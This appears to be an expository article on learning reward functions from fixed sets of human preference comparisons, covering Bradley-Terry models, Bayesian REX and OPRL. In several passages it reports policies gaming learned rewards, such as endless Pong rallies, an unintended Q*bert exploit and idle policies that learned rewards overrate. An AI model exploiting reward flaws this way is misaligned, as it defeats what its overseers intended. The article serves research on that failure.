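# Learning reward functions from fixed sets of human preference data

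## What can be learned from a fixed set of comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns behaviour that raises a numerical score. The rule that assigns the score is the reward function, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A simple formula based on the robot's sensor readings captures such a task only roughly, so training can produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. People who can't write the formula can often still watch two attempts and pick the better one. Preference-based reward learning looks for a reward function that would explain such choices.

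In much of this work, people record a system's behaviour and compare pieces of it before learning starts. This is attractive where new trials are slow or dangerous, but the learner cannot ask the judge for more comparisons or try an action it is unsure about. How well such a fixed dataset can determine the reward function depends partly on the mathematics of comparisons and partly on what else is available to the learner.

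### A robot in a maze

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, use recordings that contain only a simulated robot's short trips between random places in a small maze. A person instead wants the robot to circle the maze counter-clockwise endlessly, and conveys this only by comparing clips.

At each moment the robot is in a *state*, here its position and velocity, and takes an *action*, here a push in some direction. The maze and its physics (the *environment*) determine the next state. A *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count slightly less, because they are multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay.

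The *Q-function* is the total future reward expected after taking an action in a state and then following a given policy. It can differ sharply from the reward. Suppose every step along the circuit in the correct direction earns 1, every other step earns 0, and γ is 0.9. At one junction, turning left earns 0 but leads onto the circuit, where every later step earns 1, so its Q-value is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + … = 9. Turning right earns 1 but leads to a dead end, so its Q-value is 1. Turning right therefore has the higher reward but the lower Q-value.

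A *segment* is a short stretch of recorded states and actions that the judge sees as one clip. A *preference dataset* is a stored set of segment pairs, each labeled with the judge's preference, and it contains no rewards for the segments. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) uses the labels 0 and 1 for the two possible choices and 0.5 for a tie. Christiano and colleagues also let the judge mark a pair as impossible to compare, and dropped those pairs.

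### From choices to numbers

Nearly all the methods connect choices to rewards through the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write R(A) for the sum of the rewards over the steps of segment A. The model assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))).

This is the logistic function of the difference between the two totals. The probability is one half when the totals are equal and approaches 1 as A's total rises further above the other. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work similarly, where the difference between two players' Elo points gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

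If segment A has a total of 3 and segment B a total of 1, the difference is 2 and the model predicts that the judge will choose A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−2), about 0.88. Training usually measures how badly such predictions fit the labels with the *cross-entropy loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's actual choice. If the judge chose A, the loss is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13. If the judge chose B, which the model gave a probability of about 0.12, the loss is about 2.13. The loss for a tie is the average of these two losses, about 1.13, and is smallest when the segments' totals are equal.

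The reward model is usually a neural network that maps a state and an action to a number. Training adds up these numbers over each segment, computes the loss over the stored pairs, and adjusts the network to lower it. A label leads to a larger adjustment when the model gave it a lower probability. Suppose the model gives A a 0.88 probability of being preferred to B. If the judge chose A, raising A's total relative to B's by a small amount lowers the loss by 0.12 times that amount. If the judge chose B, lowering A's total relative to B's by the same amount lowers the loss by 0.88 times that amount.

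The formula uses only the totals, so one label does not show which step made a clip good. The network can learn this only because similar states appear in many clips, some preferred and some not. Ren and Xie (2026) proved in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that the learned policy's shortfall grows by an extra factor of the episode's length when each recorded episode has one noisy total score instead of a reward at every step. They also proved that no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case. Their guarantee for preference labels depends on length in the same way.

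The formula also makes assumptions about the judge. Kim and colleagues name two of them, that the reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action, and that every step in a clip counts equally. People watching a video may instead judge a later event in light of an earlier one, or remember mainly the striking moments. Judges also make mistakes, which the formula treats as vanishingly rare when the gap is wide, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time. In the worked example, this lowers the prediction from 0.88 to about 0.84, and even the largest gap can't raise it above 0.95.

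Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) raise a deeper objection in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. They compare two clips, each two steps long, from a task in which every step has a reward of −1. Both clips total −2, so the Bradley–Terry model gives each a 0.5 probability of being preferred. But one clip shows optimal behaviour, while the other leaves the system 4 points worse off than it could have been. Most people would presumably prefer the optimal one. Knox and colleagues therefore favour a model in which the judge compares *regret*, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. With regrets of 0 and 4, the same logistic function gives the optimal clip a 0.98 probability of being preferred. Earlier work from the same group found that regret explained a set of real human choices better than summed reward did. The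 summed-reward model is still the standard, and Knox and colleagues also offer an explanation of why it tends to work anyway. What it learns from regret-based choices can still lead to good policies, under conditions that they specify.

### What comparisons leave open

No number of comparisons between segments of equal length can determine a constant added to the reward of every step, even if the judge fits the model perfectly. If both segments have ten steps, adding a constant c to each step's reward raises both totals by 10c, so the difference between them and the model's prediction stay the same.

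Adding a constant c to the reward at every step does change the predicted preference when the segments differ in length. If A has 10 steps and B has 12, A's total rises by 10c and B's by 12c, so the difference shifts by 2c. If the original totals are again 3 and 1, and c is 1, both totals become 13 and the predicted preference for A falls from 0.88 to 0.50. Most studies avoid this problem by cutting all segments to the same length, but the constant in the learned reward then depends on incidental details of training.

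Whether the arbitrary constant matters depends on the task. If every episode lasts equally long, the constant changes every policy's score by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The constant can matter if the maze has an exit that ends the episode. If it makes some loop through the maze add up to more than zero, then without discounting a robot that maximises reward will circle for ever. If every loop adds up to less than zero, the robot will head for the exit. Either behaviour may be unrelated to what the judge wanted. Knox and colleagues tested the effect in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, comparing two ways of using the learned function: as a reward to accumulate over time, or as a direct guide to the best action at each step. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the better one could be predicted from the sign of the best loop's total and whether the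 truly best policy ends the episode.

Comparisons between segments of equal length don't determine whether a constant c has been added to every reward. One remedy is to let segments continue past the end of an episode, with a reward of zero for every later step, which fixes the zero point of the reward scale. Christiano and colleagues instead removed variable-length episodes and shifted the learned rewards to average zero. In a task that never ends, the constant adds c / (1 − γ) to every Q-value, or 100c when γ is 0.99. *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) fits a Q-function directly to the comparisons, so it has to add a penalty on large rewards to determine the constant.

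Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what would stay unknown even with unlimited data. If the judge compares stretches of every length and errs exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the comparisons determine the reward of everything that can happen in the environment. This is consistent with the argument about the constant because their result allows comparisons between a single step and an empty clip, which totals zero whatever the constant is. Stored sets of equal-length clips contain no such comparisons, and Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of limits on length to future work.

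Comparisons of complete episodes reveal less about the reward function than comparisons of fragments. Suppose we assign each state in the maze a number, called its potential, and give all starting states the same potential. We then add to each step's reward the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. Over a complete episode, these additions cancel except for the starting state's potential, which is the same for every episode, so no comparison can detect them. Fortunately, this change, known as potential shaping, doesn't affect which policies are best.

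A judge who errs in the assumed way is more informative than one who never errs, because the frequency of errors shows how far apart two totals are, whereas faultless choices show only their order. The order alone is not enough to settle choices that involve chance. Suppose three routes have totals of 3, 1 and 0, and a slippery corner leads to the best or the worst with equal chance. Taking the corner is worth 1.5 on average, which is more than the middle route. If the best total were 1.5 instead of 3, the order of the routes would be the same, but the corner would be worth only 0.75, less than the middle route. Many experiments use *scripted labels*, which a program produces by comparing true rewards. Christiano and colleagues used a program that always picked the clip with the higher true total. When labels are this consistent, a reward model that already ranks every pair correctly can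 lower its loss further by scaling up all its outputs. In the worked example, a factor of 5 takes the loss from 0.13 to 0.00005. The size of the learned rewards then depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large values, and hardly on the judge.

### The loop of 2017

The method that made preference learning practical for deep neural networks collected comparisons during training instead of using a fixed dataset. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes in parallel. A policy acted in the environment and trained on the current reward model's scores. The system picked pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and sent them to a person to compare, favouring pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed. The reward model trained on all the labels collected so far. With 700 human labels, the method performed nearly as well as ordinary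 reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks.

The loop corrects itself because when the policy finds behaviour that the reward model overrates, that behaviour soon appears in the clips and the judge marks it down. To test how much this mattered, Christiano and colleagues gathered labels only at the beginning and let the policy go on training in the live environment, where it performed poorly. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. They concluded that human feedback generally has to be interwoven with training.

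It is hard to generalise from this experiment to other stored data. All its labels came from early in training, when the policy had learned almost nothing, so the clips could show little of what a competent player does. A dataset with more varied behaviour might have worked much better. Shin and colleagues' results suggest this, since they trained a robot to orbit in a full circuit without collecting any new driving data, although they did collect new labels.

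### Four kinds of access

Papers use "offline" to describe very different situations. At least four kinds of access need to be distinguished, and a method can have more than one.

**Stored labels only.** The learner has only the labelled pairs. This is less common than it sounds. Hejna and Sadigh come close in one set of experiments on simulated robot arms, where they trained the policy only on the labelled segments, using 500 to 4,000 comparisons per task. But they reported the best average performance along the learning curve, and finding that point takes trials in the simulator.

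**New labels on old recordings.** The robot collects no new recordings, but a person can compare more clips from the archive, so the set of comparisons can grow. Shin and colleagues work this way, as do Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *OPRIDE*, where they aim to learn more from each question.

**Extra unlabelled recordings.** The learner has many recordings of behaviour from the same environment, but only a small part of them has preference labels and none has rewards. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the standard setting. *Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes the recordings as the source of information about how the environment behaves, and the preferences as the source of the task. Typically, a reward model is trained on the labelled pairs and then scores every step in the recordings, so its mistakes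 spread through the whole dataset. On two simulated walking tasks, Yang, Hsu and colleagues found that these learned rewards bunched in the middle of the range and lost much of the true pattern. Policies chosen using the learned rewards earned substantially less than policies chosen using the true rewards.

**A live environment after the reward is fixed.** After labelling ends, the policy still trains by acting. Examples include Christiano and colleagues' test with early labels and much training of language models, where a model writes new responses and a frozen reward model gives each a single score. The policy can discover what its actions lead to, but it can also find behaviour that the reward model overrates, with no judge to correct the scores.

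The combinations look like this in the work described so far:

| Work | New labels during learning | Recordings beyond the labelled pairs | Policy trains in a live environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, full loop | Yes | Yes, produced continually | Yes |
| Christiano and colleagues, early labels | Only at the start | Yes, produced continually | Yes |
| Shin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
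| Kim and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Hejna and Sadigh, robot-arm tests | No | No | No |

Results from different rows are hard to compare. A method may need few labels because its judge answers well-chosen questions, or because it uses a million unlabelled steps that another method didn't have.

### Coverage

*Coverage* is the extent to which the data contain the behaviours that the learned reward will have to score. If all the labelled clips come from the western half of a maze, the reward model can still score behaviour in the eastern half, but those scores are extrapolations. The recordings need coverage too, because if a robot never turned left at some junction, they don't show where that turn leads. Good coverage in the recordings doesn't guarantee good coverage in the labels, since only a small part of a large archive may be labelled.

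The data does not always need to contain the whole desired behaviour. No recording in the maze shows a complete circuit, but together the short trips pass through the places that a circuit needs, and training can join them up. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain why this helps so much. Consider a robot that chose between two actions at random for ten steps. Any particular sequence of ten turns up about once in 1,024 attempts, so a method that requires the whole sequence in the data requires a great many recordings. A method that works state by state requires only the single actions, each of which turns up half the time. However, joining up pieces relies on the reward being Markovian. If the judge wants three laps and then a stop, position and velocity alone do not show when to stop.

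Theory distinguishes all-policy coverage, which requires data on whatever any candidate policy might do, from single-policy coverage, which requires data only on what one good policy does. The second is far more realistic for an archive that nobody designed for the purpose. Ren and Xie's guarantee requires only single-policy coverage, measured as a ratio between how often each state and action occurs under the good policy and how often it occurs in the recordings.

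### Training without the environment

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy from recorded data alone, and the policy acts in the environment only after training has finished. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it by a dataset that is collected once and never altered during training. Many methods learn a Q-function from recorded steps, using the rule that the Q-value of an action should equal its reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in the next state. In the preference setting, the reward comes from the reward model. The action with the highest Q-value may never appear in the data, in which case its Q-value is only the network's extrapolation, and taking the maximum tends to select overestimates. These errors then spread to the Q-values of earlier states. A robot that could act in a maze during training would try the overestimated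 action, hit the wall and lower the estimate, but offline training doesn't allow this correction. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two common responses: keep the learned policy close to the one that produced the data, or use deliberately low estimates of future reward.

*Pessimism* is the general form of the second response. It scores a behaviour by a low estimate of its reward when the data contain little about it. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) does this by subtracting a penalty that grows with uncertainty. Online methods often add a bonus of the same form to encourage exploration, but the offline method subtracts it because it cannot collect new data. Suppose one corridor appears in 500 clips, with an estimated reward of 3 and a margin of error of 0.2, and another appears in two clips, with an estimate of 4 and a margin of 2. The plain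 estimates favour the second corridor, but subtracting the margins gives 2.8 and 2, which favours the first. If the second corridor's true reward is 4, the robot misses the better route and cannot discover this without new labels or new driving.

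## Bayesian inference over reward functions: Bayesian REX

A reward network trained in the usual way gives an estimated reward but no margin of error to subtract from it. Many reward functions can fit the same labels about equally well, and training produces only one of them. Bayesian methods instead keep a probability distribution over reward functions. They start with a *prior*, the distribution before any comparisons, and use the preference labels to update it to a *posterior*. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using a posterior to find policies that are robust to the remaining uncertainty and to gather new data where that uncertainty matters most. A third use, in the 2019 method Bayesian REX, is to check a finished policy before anyone relies on it. Bayesian REX computes its posterior from a dozen ranked recordings of a video game.

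### T-REX: one reward function from ranked recordings

Bayesian REX builds on T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), which Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, recordings of someone performing the task. Most such methods look for a reward function that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, so the trained policy rarely does much better than the demonstrator. T-REX instead looks for one that gives higher-ranked demonstrations more total reward. The demonstrations can all be poor, as long as the differences between higher- and lower-ranked ones indicate how to improve.

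The reward network takes a few frames of the game screen as input and trains on the Bradley–Terry cross-entropy loss. Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, so Brown and colleagues cut about 6,000 pairs of fragments from them, each fragment 50 to 100 frames long, and labeled each pair by the ranking of the full demonstrations. The fragment from the better demonstration never started earlier in the game than the other, which encouraged rewards that rise with progress. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then trained a policy on the frozen reward for 50 million frames of live play.

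A partly trained game-playing program produced the demonstrations, and the true game scores determined their ranking, so the labels were scripted. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. In the eighth, Hero, it scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a decisive result. A high score is weak evidence that the reward function is right. In Q\*bert, the policy scored 32,345.8, while the best demonstration scored 800, even though the learned reward tracked the true score poorly. The policy had found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge, which no demonstration contained.

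Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX with wrong labels. On a simulated hopping robot, it tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairs. When crowd workers compared the Atari recordings, 12% to 37% of the pairs were labeled wrong, depending on the game, even after a majority vote among six people. T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

### Why the classical Bayesian method is slow

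Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, already produced a posterior, but from demonstrated actions instead of comparisons. It assumes that the demonstrator picks action *a* in state *s* with probability

P(a in s | R) = e^(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ_b e^(β Q\*(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions *b*, and Q\* is the Q-function of the best policy for the candidate reward R. The number β, which is zero or more, says how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. At the maze junction described earlier, turning left had a Q-value of 9 and turning right a Q-value of 1. With β = 0.1, the demonstrator turns left with probability 0.69, and with β = 1 almost always. A recorded left turn then counts as evidence for every reward function under which left is the better turn.

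Computing the 9 requires finding the best behaviour under that particular reward, so the method has to solve the control problem again for each new candidate. Brown and Niekum (2019) estimated in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* that a single candidate for an Atari game would take more than ten hours of reinforcement learning. At that rate, evaluating 100,000 candidates one after another would take over a century.

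### How Bayesian REX avoids solving the control problem

The same workshop paper proposed the solution, and Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) developed it in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. They replaced the likelihood of actions with the likelihood of preferences. Judging how well a candidate reward explains a comparison then requires only adding up its rewards along the two recordings, without a Q-function or new gameplay.

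Adding up the rewards would still be slow if every candidate were a different deep network. Bayesian REX therefore trains one network in advance, freezes everything except its last layer, and considers only different weights for that layer. The frozen part turns each state *s* into a list of 64 numbers, its features φ(s), and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = w · φ(s).

The total reward of a recording τ is then w · Φ(τ), where Φ(τ) is the sum of φ(s) over all its states. This sum does not depend on the weights *w*, so the program computes it once for each recording and stores it. The likelihood of the whole preference dataset is the product, over all pairs, of

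1 / (1 + e^(−β (w · Φ(better) − w · Φ(worse)))).

The posterior probability of *w* is proportional to this likelihood times the prior.

Suppose, for example, that there are two features, progress around the maze and time spent moving, and that clip A has feature sums (3, 10) and clip B has (1, 12). The candidate w = (1, 0) rewards only progress, so the clips' total rewards are 3 and 1. The candidate w = (0, 1) rewards only time, so the totals are 10 and 12. If the judge prefers A and β is 1, the probability of that choice is 0.88 under the first candidate and 0.12 under the second. If these are the only candidates and they have equal prior probability, their posterior probabilities are also 0.88 and 0.12. A second label of the same kind raises the first candidate's posterior probability to 0.98.

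With 64 weights there are far too many candidates to list, so Bayesian REX uses *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a way of drawing samples from a distribution by a random walk. Starting from random weights, the program repeatedly does the following:

1. It adds a little random noise to the current weights and rescales them to length 1.
2. It divides the posterior probability of the new weights by that of the old ones.
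3. If the ratio is at least 1, it moves to the new weights. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio.
4. It records where it now is.

In the long run, the walk spends time in each region in proportion to the region's posterior probability. In the two-candidate example, it would always accept a move from the time reward to the progress reward and would accept the reverse move 13.5% of the time, so it would spend 88% of its steps at the progress reward.

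The fast version reduces computation from the order of mTN|R| to mT|R| + mkN, where *m* is the number of recordings, *T* their length, *N* the number of candidates, *k* the number of features and |R| the computation in one pass through the network. With 12 recordings of 1,000 frames each and 64 features, the slow version would need 12,000 network passes for every candidate. The fast version needs those passes only once, plus 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications per candidate. Brown and colleagues generated 100,000 candidates from 66 preference labels in about five minutes on a laptop, without using its graphics processor. The candidates are steps of a random walk, so neighbouring ones are nearly identical. For the main experiments, Brown and colleagues ran 200,000 steps, discarded the first 5,000 and thinned out the rest.

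Comparisons can carry less information than good demonstrations. On 100 random six-by-six grid worlds, small enough for the classical method, Brown and colleagues measured how far each method's policies fell short of the optimum. With two ranked recordings of random behaviour, and hence a single comparison, Bayesian REX fell short by 1.779, while the classical method fell short by only 0.044 with two optimal demonstrations. With 20 recordings each, Bayesian REX fell short by 0.006 and the classical method by 0.009. When the classical method received the random recordings instead, it fell short by about 3, because it assumes a competent demonstrator.

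### Scores on five Atari games

Brown and colleagues reused T-REX's 12 demonstrations and again took the rankings from the true scores. They hid the score and the number of lives from the learner. They trained policies with PPO on two rewards from the posterior; one was the average of the samples and the other was the most probable sample. They also compared against GAIL, an imitation method that trains a policy until a classifier can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. GAIL can't use rankings, so they gave it ten demonstrations comparable to the best of the 12.

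| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX, average reward | Bayesian REX, most probable reward | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,504.7 | 5,870.3 | 3,335.7 | 355.5 |
| Breakout | 32 | 390.7 | 393.1 | 221.3 | 0.28 |
| Enduro | 84 | 487.7 | 135.0 | 586.8 | 0.28 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 734.7 | 606.0 | 747.3 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,118.8 | 961.3 | 1,032.5 | 370.2 |

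Bayesian REX beat the best demonstration in all five games and beat T-REX in three. It lost to T-REX in Enduro and, narrowly, in Seaquest. Its lead over T-REX in Space Invaders is small compared with the standard deviation between individual plays, which was 483. Bayesian inference may have contributed little to the two large wins, in Beam Rider and Breakout, because Bayesian REX also had extra training for its features and passed raw rewards to PPO, while T-REX first squashed them into a fixed range.

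Neither policy's training accounts for uncertainty about the reward. Total reward is linear in the weights, so a policy's average return over all the samples equals its return under the average weights. Training on the average reward therefore treats a behaviour with a return of 10 under every sample the same as one with a return of 1,000 under half the samples and −980 under the other half. Training on the most probable reward disregards the other samples. Brown and colleagues used the spread of the samples only to evaluate policies after training, and left safe policy training to future work.

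### The policy that does nothing

To evaluate a policy, Brown and colleagues ran it for 100 games and averaged the feature sums. The dot product of this average and each sampled weight vector is the policy's predicted return under that reward. The 5th percentile of these returns is a cautious estimate, since the predicted return is higher under 95% of the sampled rewards.

The Bayesian REX paper tested this in Beam Rider, a shooting game, on four policies of increasing skill, A to D, and a fifth that never presses a button. Because of a quirk of the game, the idle policy survives until the emulator ends the episode after 99,994 steps.

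| Beam Rider policy | Predicted mean return | 5th percentile | True score | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 480.6 | 1,372.6 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 | 2,965.0 |
| Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994.0 |

The policy that does nothing has the highest mean predicted return. Better players survive longer, so a reward function that gives a small positive reward at every step explains much of the ranking. The idle policy's mean predicted reward is only about 0.001 per step, a twelfth of policy A's, but it adds up over nearly 100,000 steps. The problem is visible in the 5th percentile of its predicted return, which is −1,557.1. Some of the sampled reward functions slightly penalize each idle step, and that penalty adds up over the same number of steps.

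But a policy can also have a low percentile merely because it is unlike the demonstrations. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break a wall of bricks, the policy trained on the most probable reward had an actual game score of about 400, while the best demonstration scored 32. Yet the 5th percentile of the policy's predicted return was −370.2, far below that of the policy that never releases the ball. Brown and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations never reached the top layers of bricks, so they could not rule out a reward function that favors breaking only the lower ones.

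They then added one recording of each policy and ranked the good one above the original 12 and the idle one below them. The two placements imply up to 25 new pairs. After the program had sampled again, both verdicts were right:

| Breakout policy | True score | Mean before | 5th percentile before | Mean after | 5th percentile after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
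| Trained on most probable reward | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

With the original labels alone, someone who chose by the 5th percentile would have picked policy D and missed a policy that scored almost ten times as much. The corridor example illustrated the same drawback of pessimism. The correction also required new recordings and a judge who was still available, and a fixed dataset provides neither.

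The 5th percentile can also overrate a bad policy. In the submarine game Seaquest, the idle policy again survived for 99,994 steps and scored 0, but its 5th percentile was 842.5, against 25.3 for the best of the four partly trained policies. Nearly all the sampled reward functions gave reward for staying alive, so the 95% bound, which depends on those samples, was misleadingly high. Adding one ranked recording of idle play lowered the idle policy's 5th percentile to −578.2.

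Length explains many of these errors, but not all. When one of the researchers played Space Invaders in several deliberate styles, hiding behind a barrier without shooting had a higher predicted return than shooting only some columns of aliens, which had a true score of 315. After every recording was cut to 600 steps, the three highest-scoring styles had the highest predicted returns. But in a Beam Rider test, the ranking was still wrong even though every policy ran for 2,000 steps. A policy trained on the learned reward had a predicted mean return of 68.1 and a 5th percentile of 38.1, compared with 36.7 and 19.5 for a policy trained on the true score. The first policy's true score was only 649.4, while the second's was 2,135.2. Training on the learned reward had produced behaviour that this reward overrates, and the posterior did not reveal the problem.

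### Features, noise and access to the game

All the sampled rewards share the same frozen features. If the features omit something people care about, no choice of weights can express it, and the posterior can be narrow and wrong. Brown and colleagues trained the features on the 12 demonstrations by having the network reconstruct the screen and predict the player's action, the next state and the number of steps between two frames. They also included T-REX's ranking loss. Adding that loss raised the score of the better of the two resulting policies from 180.4 to 5,870.3 in Beam Rider and from 0 to 487.7 in Enduro. The ranking loss alone was enough for some games, and in Space Invaders it did better than the combination. However, it uses the preference labels to shape the features, and the sampling then uses the same labels again, which may make the posterior narrower than 66 comparisons justify.

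Hejna and Sadigh later re-implemented Bayesian REX with random projections of the states and actions in place of learned features. They used real human preferences, and offline reinforcement learning instead of live play. On a simulated two-legged walker with recordings of mixed quality, Bayesian REX got a normalised score of 10.3, compared with 68.8 for an ordinary reward network and 73.1 for the true reward. On the other seven tasks it scored between 30.4 and 99.6. Its average score was below the ordinary network's on all eight tasks, sometimes by very little. These results are limited evidence about Bayesian inference itself, because the re-implementation lacked the learned features that the original method relies on. They show that sampling over the last layer can't make up for poor features.

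The noise level β is a second assumption. In the Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues fixed both β and the length of the weight vector at 1, so the data could not change the judge's assumed reliability. In the two-candidate example, one label makes the progress reward 2.7 times as likely as the time reward when β is 0.5, 7.4 times when β is 1, and about 22,000 times when β is 5. If β is too high, a single mistaken label can eliminate the correct reward. The Atari scores and bounds don't test this because the scripted labels contained no mistakes, but the crowd workers' errors suggest that it matters.

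Recent work in robotics relaxes this assumption. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) sets β separately for each question, based on the features the person is likely to attend to. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) keeps β but changes what the judge is assumed to compare. When a robot's action can have several outcomes, people may give unlikely ones more or less weight than their probability warrants. Under a model that uses plain averages, this can look like a difference in what they value.

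The third assumption is that policies can be run in the environment. Inferring the reward doesn't require playing the game, but the rest of the Atari procedure uses 50 million frames to train each policy and 100 plays to evaluate one. The percentile check on an idle policy also required running that policy for 99,994 steps. Where trials are dangerous, the policy's feature sums would have to come from recordings, which would add uncertainty that the posterior over rewards doesn't include.

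### Faster and broader posteriors

Later methods mostly keep the preference likelihood but replace the random walk, often with the *Laplace approximation*, which finds the most probable weights and fits a bell-shaped distribution around them. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies it to the last layer of a reward network. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) applies it to a flexible non-linear reward over the outcomes a user experiences. *RewardUQ* (2026) and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) extend the use of uncertain last-layer weights to language models, which a later section covers. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the classical sampling approach, which learns from demonstrations, to continuous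 environments, though it still requires a lot of computation. It argues that exact samples are useful partly as a check on faster approximations.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) extends inference beyond the last layer. Its method, PreferenceEKF, lets weights throughout the network vary, but only along 200 directions, usually taken from the path of an initial training run. It represents the posterior over those directions as a Gaussian and updates it once for each new label, without revisiting earlier ones. On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 labels each, it ran over 40 times faster than a random walk over last-layer weights. It predicted held-out preferences at least as well as the four alternatives, which included ensembles and dropout, the less computationally demanding approximations covered in the next section. Policies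 trained offline on the learned rewards did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, or slightly worse, but the choice of method made little difference to their performance.

A program generated those labels from the Bradley–Terry model, including its random errors, so the assumed model of the labeler was correct. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from crowd workers, none of the methods predicted the choices well. They attribute this to disagreement among the workers, which a distribution with a single peak cannot represent. Bayesian REX's random walk can in principle visit several peaks, but its likelihood still assumes that all the labels reflect one reward function.

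## Choosing which recorded clips to compare: OPRL

Correcting Bayesian REX's worst errors required new recordings and new labels. Often no new recordings can be made, but a person can still answer questions about the old ones. For example, a hospital cannot try out treatments just to see which result a doctor prefers, but the doctor can compare past cases. Offline Preference-based Reward Learning (OPRL) uses only questions about existing recordings. Shin, Brown and Dragan first described it, as OPAL, in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), and extended it in their 2023 paper with the maze robot.

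OPRL looks for pairs of clips on which plausible reward functions predict different preferences, because a comparison adds almost no information when they all predict the same one.

### From a pool of clips to a policy

The procedure has six steps:

1. The program cuts the recordings into short clips and forms a pool of random pairs.
2. A person labels a few random pairs, and several reward models train on these labels with the Bradley–Terry loss.
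3. The program scores every pair in the pool by how uncertain the reward models are about it, and the person labels the pair with the highest score.
4. The reward models train again on all the labels so far. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for a set number of rounds.
5. The learned reward function scores every step in the archive, including steps that nobody compared.
6. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on the scored archive.

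In two simulated mazes, Shin and colleagues started with 5 random pairs and added one pair per round. For the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with more complicated states, they started with 50 pairs and added 10 per round.

Step 3 needs a measure of uncertainty, and OPRL replaces the Bayesian posterior with one of two approximations that take less computation. An *ensemble* is several networks, here seven, trained on the same labels from different random starting weights. Their predictions tend to agree on clips like the labelled ones and differ elsewhere. *Dropout* uses a single network and switches off a random part of its last layer on each pass, so 30 passes give 30 somewhat different predictions. Neither method guarantees that the spread of predictions matches the real uncertainty. All seven networks can make the same wrong prediction about a pair of clips, and OPRL will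 then not select that pair for labelling.

### Disagreement and information gain

The simpler selection score is the networks' disagreement, p(1 − p), where *p* is the fraction of networks that predict the judge will prefer clip A to clip B. If four of seven networks favor one clip, the disagreement is 4/7 × 3/7, or about 0.24. If six do, it is about 0.12, and if all seven do, it is zero.

Disagreement ignores how confident each network is. The alternative, *information gain*, takes this into account by using entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an answer is. The entropy of a yes-or-no answer is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. If network *i* gives A a probability p_i of being preferred, and p̄ is the average over M networks, the score is

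information gain = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_i H(p_i),

where H is the entropy. The score is high when the networks as a group cannot predict the answer but each network is sure of its own prediction.

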